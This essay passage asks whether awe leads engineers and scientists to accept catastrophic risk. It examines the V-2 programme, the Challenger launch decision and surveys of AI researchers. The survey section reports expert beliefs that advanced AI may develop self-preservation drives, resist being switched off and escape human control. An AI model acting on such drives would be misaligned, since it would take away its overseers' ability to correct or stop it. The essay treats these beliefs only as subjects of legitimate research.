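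The tears may have come from relief as much as awe. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the historian Michael Neufeld quotes a letter Dornberger had sent to Peenemünde four days earlier. Dornberger warned that his own superiors were losing trust in the team, that Hitler did not believe in the guidance system, and that the armaments minister doubted the team would succeed. A third failure could have endangered the whole programme.

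Dornberger's speech about spaceflight also comes from the memoirs he published in the 1950s, which Neufeld has found unreliable on other matters. In them, Dornberger presents July 1943 as the moment Hitler was won over, and leaves out a meeting in August 1941 at which Hitler had already called the missile revolutionary. After the war, Dornberger had good reason to emphasise that he had been thinking about space, because he had built weapons for Hitler.

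### Why von Braun took the army's money

The army wanted a weapon from the beginning. Karl Becker, the ordnance officer who started the work, had helped develop the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from about 80 miles away in 1918. In 1936, Dornberger required the A-4 to have twice the gun's range and a hundred times its payload.

Wernher von Braun, the technical director, had come from an amateur rocket club. The army recruited him in late 1932, when he was a twenty-year-old student, and paid for his doctoral research. His biographer, Neufeld, told Tedeschi in the interview *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know* that von Braun had wanted since the 1920s to lead an expedition to the moon himself. Neufeld said this dream made him "all too willing" to take money from anyone who would let him build rockets. A review of the biography in The New York Review of Books similarly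 argues that von Braun pushed for a rocket that could reach space and did not care whether the army had a sensible use for it.

The fascination clearly came before the decision, as the hypothesis requires, but it is less clear that the fascination was awe. Wanting to lead an expedition to the moon sounds more like ambition than like the small self, though few people would want that without also finding space wonderful.

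In *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*, Neufeld recounts how von Braun presented himself after the war as an apolitical scientist who only wanted to go into space. That dream was a convenient excuse, but some evidence of it dates from before he needed one. According to the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the Gestapo arrested him in March 1944, apparently for saying while drunk at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that the "main task" was to build a "spaceship".

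Von Braun had more ordinary motives too. He was a nationalist from a family with many army officers, so working for the army did not trouble him. The army also gave him an extraordinary career, with 400 people working for him at 25 and 5,000 at 30. His superiors told the army leadership that Germany must not fall behind other countries in a missile race, although they had only sketchy information about what those countries were doing.

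Von Braun's dream of spaceflight best explains why he joined the rocket programme in 1932, when Hitler was not yet in power and nobody had suggested using prisoners. Neufeld says that von Braun then "sleep-walked into a Faustian bargain", working for the regime without thinking about what that meant. On this account, leaving became harder as the demands grew worse.

### Forced labour

By 1942 Germany was very short of workers, so the rocket programme turned to foreign labourers, then prisoners of war, and finally concentration-camp prisoners. In spring 1943 an armaments ministry committee recommended using camp prisoners to build the missile. Neufeld finds that Dornberger and the Peenemünde factory managers took up the suggestion willingly, so they could not fairly blame the SS for forcing it on them. The first prisoners arrived in June. After British bombers struck Peenemünde in August,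 production moved to the Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels near Nordhausen, where prisoners at first slept underground in cold and filth.

Accounts differ on von Braun's part in the decision to use camp labour. Neufeld says he was not among those who made it, while the University of Alabama in Huntsville says he chaired a staff meeting on 25 August 1943 that recommended building missiles underground with camp prisoners. Both could be true, since prisoners were already at Peenemünde by then. He certainly knew about the prisoners' conditions, because he visited the tunnels at least a dozen times and walked through the sleeping quarters.

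In August 1944 von Braun wrote to a director of the Mittelwerk that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp to find prisoners with technical skills, and had arranged their transfer with the camp's commandant. Stuhlinger and Neufeld (2003), in *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor*, disagree about what he intended. Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who had worked with him, remembered von Braun hoping to rescue a few scientists, including the French professor Charles Sadron, by eventually moving them to Peenemünde. Sadron wrote in 1947 that von Braun had been almost generous to him. Neufeld replies that good intentions would not remove von Braun's responsibility for the transfer, and that von Braun does not mention a move to Peenemünde in the letter. He asks for privileges for Sadron, to make him more willing to work, but most of the letter is about finding workshop space so that test equipment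 would be ready by 1 September.

Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths to the V-2 programme. The missile itself killed about 5,000 people.

Von Braun and his colleagues tolerated harm that was already happening to other people, whereas people who accept a risk hope the harm won't happen. Anyone who walked through the Mittelwerk tunnels could see prisoners being harmed. In the decision rule, the probability of harm was effectively 100%, so the decision depended on how much the prisoners' lives counted in L. Peenemünde could therefore show, at most, that wonder makes other people's losses seem smaller, not whether it makes people gamble with everyone's safety.

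Even that is hard to show, because managers throughout the German war economy exploited forced labour, and most of them were not pursuing spaceflight. A shortage of workers and an impossible deadline are enough to explain the decision. Dornberger, an artilleryman who had recommended the missile to Hitler for the damage it would do to enemy morale, readily accepted camp labour. Many of von Braun's closest subordinates were also enthusiastic Nazis. To separate the dream of spaceflight from these other causes, a historian would have to find out whether the space enthusiasts at Peenemünde were more tolerant of forced labour than their colleagues were.

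Admiration for the rocket had a clearer effect on how people remembered Peenemünde. Jikeli (2014), in *Raketen und Zwangsarbeit in Peenemünde*, writes that for decades, myths that exaggerated the technical achievement concealed the forced labour there. Nye's train passengers similarly overlooked the harm while enjoying the view. But this evidence concerns the public after the war, so it doesn't show what the builders felt when they agreed to use prisoners.

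### The seals in Challenger's boosters

After the war von Braun became the first director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. By the 1980s Marshall was responsible for the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments.

When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. If it moved too slowly, hot gas blew past and could erode it, leaving the second ring to hold the gas in. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, was fairly confident in the second ring for the first 0.17 seconds, but not afterwards, because by then the joint might have opened too far. Cold made the problem worse by hardening the rubber. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, instead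 of a sponge, into a crack.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows that NASA knew the booster seals were dangerous before the launch. From December 1982 it classed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), engineers found grease between them that was "black just like coal". In July, after gas had eroded a secondary ring in another joint, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. In a memo reprinted by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly warned that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

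### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected 22°F (−6°C) before dawn and about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and the company arranged a call with NASA to discuss the cold.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. The engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with.

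People at NASA doubted that temperature made the difference, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that it might delay the launch until April.

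Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again, but both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

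Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA to go ahead.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he felt they had to prove it would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, since five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight.

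At about 11:30 Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled at his own level. Aldrich and the other top officials approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it, so they could not have been tolerating the danger the engineers had warned about. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of their opposition.

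On the morning of the launch, a crew checking for ice measured about 25°F on the surface of the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. They did not report these readings, because NASA had no rule about surface temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, the joint between the two lowest segments of the right booster failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

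### Feynman's estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared estimates from people at NASA of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that on management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

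With seven people aboard, the engineers' estimate implies 0.07 expected deaths per launch, and management's implies 0.00007. Much of the disagreement was about the size of the risk, so it does not show that the managers were more tolerant of risk than the engineers.

The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets by studying all previous rocket flights, and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Managers answered that these were unmanned rockets and that, with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

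The shuttle's working engineers put the danger about a thousand times higher than the managers did, which counts against the idea that being close to a machine produces reverence and that reverence produces complacency. Someone who agrees with Burke that knowledge weakens the sublime could reply that the engineers knew the shuttle too well to revere it, while the managers admired it from a distance. Feynman did write of management's "fantastic faith in the machinery", which sounds almost religious, but he offered two more mundane explanations. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they were so out of touch with their own engineers.

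The engineers who worked most closely with the machine were not always the most pessimistic. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were thus more than thirty times as optimistic as Marshall's, though still ten times less optimistic than NASA's management. Pride in their work, loyalty to their employer or reverence for what Feynman called "a very remarkable machine" could explain their optimism. The engineers' caution about the shuttle therefore does not rule out awe among builders, but it does show that people can work closely with a machine without becoming complacent about it.

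### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The people responsible study the problem and conclude that they can live with it. When the next flight succeeds, they come to expect what had been a warning, and they judge the next, slightly worse case against this new standard. Nobody has to be reckless or break a rule, because each step looks reasonable compared with the one before.

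The O-rings fit this closely. The designers had not expected any erosion. The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first did not see that the joint was faulty, then did not fix it, and finally regarded it as "an acceptable flight risk". Aldrich reviewed the reports prepared for each flight and found that an early one included figures for the erosion and a statement of limited concern. A later one only cited that report, and those that followed noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The booster managers no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so they did not have to log it as one.

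Feynman's favourite example was the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. He wrote that if a bridge is supposed to carry its load undamaged and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the design has failed. He compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the second.

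The shuttle's clean record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 79% of the time. Even at 1 in 25, they would happen about 38% of the time. Twenty-four successes could easily make people feel that the risk was near 1 in 100,000, even though so few flights could not establish this.

If awe had made NASA's managers tolerate risk, they should have been most lenient around the first flights. Feynman found instead that their standards slipped over time, as we would expect if they had grown used to the shuttle. The original practice was to count any crack in the blades of one of the main engine's fuel pumps as a failure. NASA later counted only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman also complained that management had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly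 as though the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of them, the teacher Christa McAuliffe, died on Challenger. Managers who thought of the shuttle as an airliner were probably no longer in awe of it.

Habituation should also make people comfortable only with dangers they have already survived. Boisjoly had partly accepted the flaw too, telling the commission that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in conditions they had experience of, even though he knew the rings were eroding. The prospect of launching far below 53°F alarmed him on 27 January. A history of flights gives people a reason to set a limit at a particular temperature, which reverence for the shuttle would not.

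Feynman saw no sign in the shuttle's software work of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines. A separate group, acting like a hostile customer, checked every program and treated any error as serious even though it had endangered no one. Everyone was working on the same spectacular machine, so awe of the shuttle cannot easily explain why only some of them relaxed their standards. A rule that every error counts, whether or not anything went wrong in flight, would prevent the kind of drift that Vaughan described.

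The evidence from Challenger favours normalization of deviance over awe as an explanation for the launch, although nobody asked the managers whether they felt awe, and they were unlikely to volunteer it at a public inquiry. Schedule pressure also helped to erode the standards. Feynman thought NASA changed its safety criteria because engineers often could not meet the original ones in time for scheduled launches.

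Lund opposed the launch at 9 p.m. the night before and supported it at 11, too soon for habituation to fully explain the change. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Because shuttles had survived the flaw for years, it was possible to argue that the seals would hold, but Lund and his colleagues apparently accepted that argument over their engineers' objections only under commercial pressure.

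## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

Social scientists have interviewed and surveyed AI researchers while the researchers are still deciding what risks to take. Interviewers have learned a little about what draws people to the work. Surveys reach far more researchers, but most of the questions are about what AI will do to the world, and hardly any are about what researchers feel or how much danger they would accept.

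### "Understanding and building stuff"

Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, analysed interviews with fifteen researchers and technologists. About half worked on AI and the rest on biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and four fifths worked in the United States. The journal received the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. One of the AI researchers interviewed said that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously.

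Each interview lasted between thirty and eighty minutes and covered the interviewee's background, the catastrophic risks they saw, and how well those risks were governed. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts, checked for overlapping labels, then reread everything and grouped the labels into four themes. They found the interviewees through contacts and recommendations and chose them for variety, so the themes show which attitudes exist among leading researchers but not how common they are.

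The most prominent theme Nathan and Hyams describe is the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding something and making it work. "Self-government" covers researchers who expect to regulate themselves because nobody else has the expertise or has tried to. They call another theme "pure incentives" because interviewees so often explained their colleagues' behaviour by salaries and funding. The last, "norms and persuasion", covers moral ideas and academic fashions.

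The interviewees mostly describe curiosity, though the engineering mindset sounds a little like reverence. One AI researcher was happier "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". Another did not care much about applications and said, "we really want to know what thinking is about". Neither mentions feeling small or overwhelmed. More than one interviewee spoke of the "beauty" of what they studied. Beauty can be part of an experience of awe, but the word could equally describe technical sweetness.

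One researcher came closer to the hypothesis, arguing that the "joy and pleasure of discovery" is so powerful that scientists will find some reason to continue whatever the dangers. This is almost exactly the claim at issue, except that it refers to joy rather than awe. But the researcher was talking about other scientists. Nathan and Hyams noticed that interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions in a profession that ignored such questions. Perhaps scientists care more than their colleagues realise, or perhaps the study attracted the few who care. Rotblat's list of other scientists' reasons for staying at Los Alamos has a similar weakness, since he too was explaining the choices of people he disagreed with.

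Curiosity could lead a researcher to disregard danger without changing any term in the decision rule. A senior AI researcher told the interviewer that he would rather not have to think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing". Someone who avoids the subject may never compare what they gain with the harm they expect, which is different from thinking the danger is low or having a high tolerance for it. They can still give a probability if a survey later asks for one, but it had no part in their decision to do the work.

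According to one computer scientist, people developing human-level AI know that someone will have to build institutions to control it, but think of this as "somebody else's job".

Incentives could produce much of the same behaviour. Several interviewees said that technical work pays best, so good problem-solvers choose it over policy, and one described people with technical expertise leaving Washington for higher salaries in California. The academics tended to think their own incentives were better. The researcher who found policy distressing was a senior academic who also had a role in industry. When the interviewer pressed him on how to make AI development less risky, he hesitated, then suggested regulating big tech.

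Interviewees also tended to worry about fields next to their own. One who had watched rules develop for DNA synthesis was "amazed" to find none in protein design. Nathan and Hyams connect this with David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time people have developed a technology, it may be too entrenched to reform. The people who could change a technology early are absorbed in making it work, while those who worry about it have little influence. Researchers' awe at their own technology would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary concentration on a hard problem.

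### Frontier researchers in 2025

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They included seven people who worked at frontier labs, four who had left one, and nine academics.

The subject was AI that does AI research. If such systems built better versions of themselves, and those did the same, progress might accelerate until it no longer needed people, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the frontier lab researchers were.

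One research scientist at a frontier lab defended the word "singularity", though people mock it. "I view it as an event horizon," the scientist said, referring to the boundary of a black hole, which an outside observer can't see past. The scientist could not picture "what it looks like to have built something that's self-improving so quickly". The remark contains both the vastness and the need for accommodation in the psychologists' definition of awe. But awe is an emotion, and the scientist mentions neither wonder nor fear; a forecaster could make the same remark calmly.

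The interviews were about how the technology might develop, what companies would do and how governments should respond, not why the participants did the work. Their answers do show how strongly they believed that competition drives companies. In twelve transcripts, participants expected labs to keep models capable of doing research to themselves to stay ahead of rivals. In ten, they expected the need for revenue and investment to push labs to release them. One professor predicted that humans would become the bottleneck in research and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". A researcher who sees the industry this way may well think that leaving it would change almost nothing, and so could stay without feeling any reverence for the technology.

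Twenty out of 25 is not a fair estimate for AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of those who agreed by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional connections and recommendations. People who had already thought hard about the danger were therefore more likely to take part.

By November 2026, belief in very capable AI had spread among academics. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an account by one academic AI researcher, describes how hard it has become to find a concrete task that researchers think AI won't be able to do soon. Some answer that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

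This looks more like habituation than awe. These researchers have changed their forecast but apparently little else. They may have gradually got used to the idea, or they may see nothing useful to do about it. They could also feel awe and keep working as usual, which a colleague would have trouble telling apart from habituation.

### What worries most researchers

Fifteen or 25 interviews can't show what a typical researcher thinks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey from University College London (UCL), open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come from about 4% of the people they invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities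 or research organisations, so the results describe academics better than frontier lab staff.

In the survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two balance, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The 87% includes people who think the benefits and risks are about even, so it does not measure enthusiasm for AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by topic. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems and 1.0% about humans losing their agency. These last four topics together account for at most about 10% of answers, since each answer could be assigned up to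 three topics.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That may have been true of many in 2024, but respondents were asked only for their single greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still name misinformation because it is already happening, so the 3.4% is not the share of researchers who take extinction seriously.

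Some respondents mainly worried that other people are too impressed by AI, and about 5% named hype. One complained that people fail to recognise current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods", and another had no worries because "it's just a software". These researchers did not revere AI in 2024, yet they worked on it. An account that treats awe as the general reason people do AI research does not explain why they do it.

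About half of the respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Those who thought AGI is inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not).

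This fits the hypothesis, because the group that worries more about catastrophe also wants to go faster, but awe is not the only possible explanation. Belief that AGI is inevitable can also make researchers want to go faster, because their own work then seems to add little to the danger, and competition can have the same effect. The worried 5% are also a small part of the group, so they may not be the same people who want to go fast. Tech Brew (2025) adds that those who thought AGI inevitable saw more benefits than risks overall.

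Tech Brew reported that about 40% of all respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This could be because of their salaries or the kind of people who join companies.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. This seems inconsistent with treating the problem as "somebody else's job", though a person can accept responsibility in a questionnaire and still leave the problem to colleagues. Nearly a quarter of the worries concerned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, for which users would be at fault. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

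### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts about the beliefs behind their widely differing views on catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

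They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for five of the statements show how far apart the groups were.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
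| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their column is best read as the opinions of a few committed people.

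Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that a misbehaving AI can simply be turned off, and that AGI should come soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8.

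So the researchers who want to go faster mostly seem to think the danger is smaller. As with NASA's managers and engineers, this disagreement is no reason to think the more optimistic group would accept more danger if they believed it was real. But wanting AGI may have made some of them more willing to believe they can switch it off.

The clusters are also indirect evidence about awe. People who compare AI to a new species are presumably more likely to feel awe than people who regard it as ordinary software. If awe made researchers tolerate catastrophic risk, the new-species group should be readier to go ahead, but in this sample they were more cautious and did not generally want AI sooner. Their awe, if they feel it, may be mostly the threatening kind. Field did not ask about feelings, however, and a few people who see AI as a successor species may welcome it.

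All of the experts were at least somewhat familiar with machine-learning algorithms, but many knew little about AI safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, or had heard only the name. 63% knew as little about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different final goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field's abstract gives an even lower figure for familiarity with this idea.

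The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field infers that better explanations would help, and they might, but people who think the danger is imaginary also have little reason to read about it. Either way, unfamiliarity is a simpler explanation than awe for some researchers' lack of concern, because a researcher who has never come across an argument for catastrophe can't be knowingly accepting the risk it describes.

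### Estimating a danger and accepting it

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely AI is to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents in AI Impacts' work put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

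Critics questioned whether such estimates are meaningful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who didn't think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Another researcher, Mitchell, ignored an invitation to take part and speculated that the survey attracted junior people and those who wanted to be heard. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if their expertise let them predict the future, and hides how uncertain they are.

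Even a careful estimate of catastrophic risk would not reveal a person's risk tolerance, which also depends on their other beliefs and values. To measure tolerance, a survey would have to ask people how much risk they would accept as well as how much they expect.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked national security experts, rather than AI researchers, to estimate the risk of catastrophe and say what level they considered acceptable. 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. Asking the same two questions in a frontier lab would distinguish researchers who are optimistic, because they put the danger below their own limit, from those who put it above their limit and keep working. The second group must either think that leaving would achieve nothing or have some other reason to stay, which an interviewer could then ask about.

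A collective pause suggests another test. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is a May 2026 project proposal on whether frontier researchers might take a personal risk and pledge to pause AI development under certain conditions. It starts from the observation that many of them are worried about the race but continue to advance it. If the condition were that most researchers at rival labs stop too, those who stay only because of competition should be willing to sign, because the pledge would remove their reason for staying. Someone held by awe or curiosity might still refuse, but so might someone with valuable shares, so a refusal would need further explanation. A signature would be fairly good evidence that awe was not what kept that person at work.

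Researchers seem to have become more willing to support restraint recently. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. How well this represents the views of people building frontier AI depends on who answered. Academics who favour a slowdown at frontier labs would mostly be restraining other people's work, and Field's results show how much a larger share of safety researchers could shift the average.

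A researcher can also support a general slowdown while continuing to work on AI, since they may expect a slowdown at every lab to reduce the danger far more than their own resignation would.

This majority is hard to compare with the 40% who opposed maximum speed in 2024, because the questions differed and the samples may have too. If opinion did shift towards caution, that would count somewhat against the hypothesis. AI became far more impressive between the two surveys, and the greater awe this inspired should have made researchers readier to go on. The public was also cautious in 2026. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

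### Does knowledge reduce awe?

Burke thought that knowledge weakens the sublime. If he was right, researchers should feel less awe of AI than the public does, and awe would be a poor explanation for what they do. None of these surveys reports how much awe researchers felt, so we have to rely on evidence about other people and on answers to other questions.

The marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel studied awe and openness to AI among consumers in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). Across data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities. The link between low AI literacy and openness was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need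 those qualities.

These results support the hypothesis because the sense of magic explained why people who knew less about AI were more open to it, while differences in how capable, ethical or threatening to humanity they thought it was did not. Awe seems to have made AI more attractive without making it look safer, which in the decision rule would raise G and leave the estimated danger unchanged. But using a chatbot is a very small risk compared with building a system that might escape human control. The results also suggest that this kind of awe should be weakest among experts, who know how AI works.

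Researchers are nevertheless more positive about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, fewer than 1% of researchers thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of respondents in a 2023 survey of the British public. 87% of researchers thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Yet both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms from a list.

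Brauner and colleagues also put the statements from their German survey to 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good or bad overall. This last difference is the closest these surveys come to measuring risk tolerance, because it concerns how much a recognised risk affects a person's judgement. However, judging a development good is not the same as deciding to build it, and the experts' careers depend on AI.

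If awe declines with knowledge while enthusiasm rises, something other than awe must explain much of the enthusiasm. Experts use the technology more and better understand what it can do. People who already like AI are also more likely to study it.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The affect heuristic predicts that few people should give this combination of answers. Scientists may rely less on feeling, or they may feel delight and fear together, as people do in some forms of awe. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive, but that was nearly five times the public's share.

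Researchers' views may also depend on how close they are to the technology. Sociologists of technology have argued that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed, who rely on it without seeing how it was made. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support this idea, which they sum up as "distance lends enchantment". It would fit the shuttle, but the UCL survey gives it only modest support. Researchers in firms, who see the product up close, worried about hype more often than those in universities (7% compared with 4%), which is consistent with the idea, but they were also more likely to dismiss the public's fears.

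Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network, but much less about why the finished network behaves as it does. Burke's assumption that people who know a thing well also understand it is therefore only partly true of AI. In the UCL survey, 3.8% of researchers named this opacity as their greatest worry, and one wrote that the field still lacks "a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI". Knowledge may remove the awe that comes from not knowing how a chatbot works at all, but an expert may still be astonished by what the network can do.

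## Reverent language in public statements by AI researchers

No survey has measured how much awe AI researchers feel, but several of the best-known researchers have described their feelings in speeches, essays and interviews. Because these statements have dates, we can compare the feelings each researcher described with the danger they named and whether they wanted AI development to speed up or slow down.

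### Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. After giving the keynote speech at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, he talked with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton said that AI would arrive no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

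Much as Teller had in his letter to Szilard, Hinton named a danger and gave a feeling as his reason for carrying on anyway, passing over more respectable reasons. The feeling was not clearly awe. He called discovery sweet and did not describe the machine as vast or overwhelming, so he probably meant curiosity or technical sweetness. The reporter heard an echo of Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" and noticed Hinton's awkward smile, so Hinton may have been half joking. He was also explaining his own choice, not arguing that anyone should go faster.

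When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, except for babies controlling their mothers. So he already had two of the worries he later made famous. He left Google in 2023 and began campaigning about the risks (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, 2025). He has since described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

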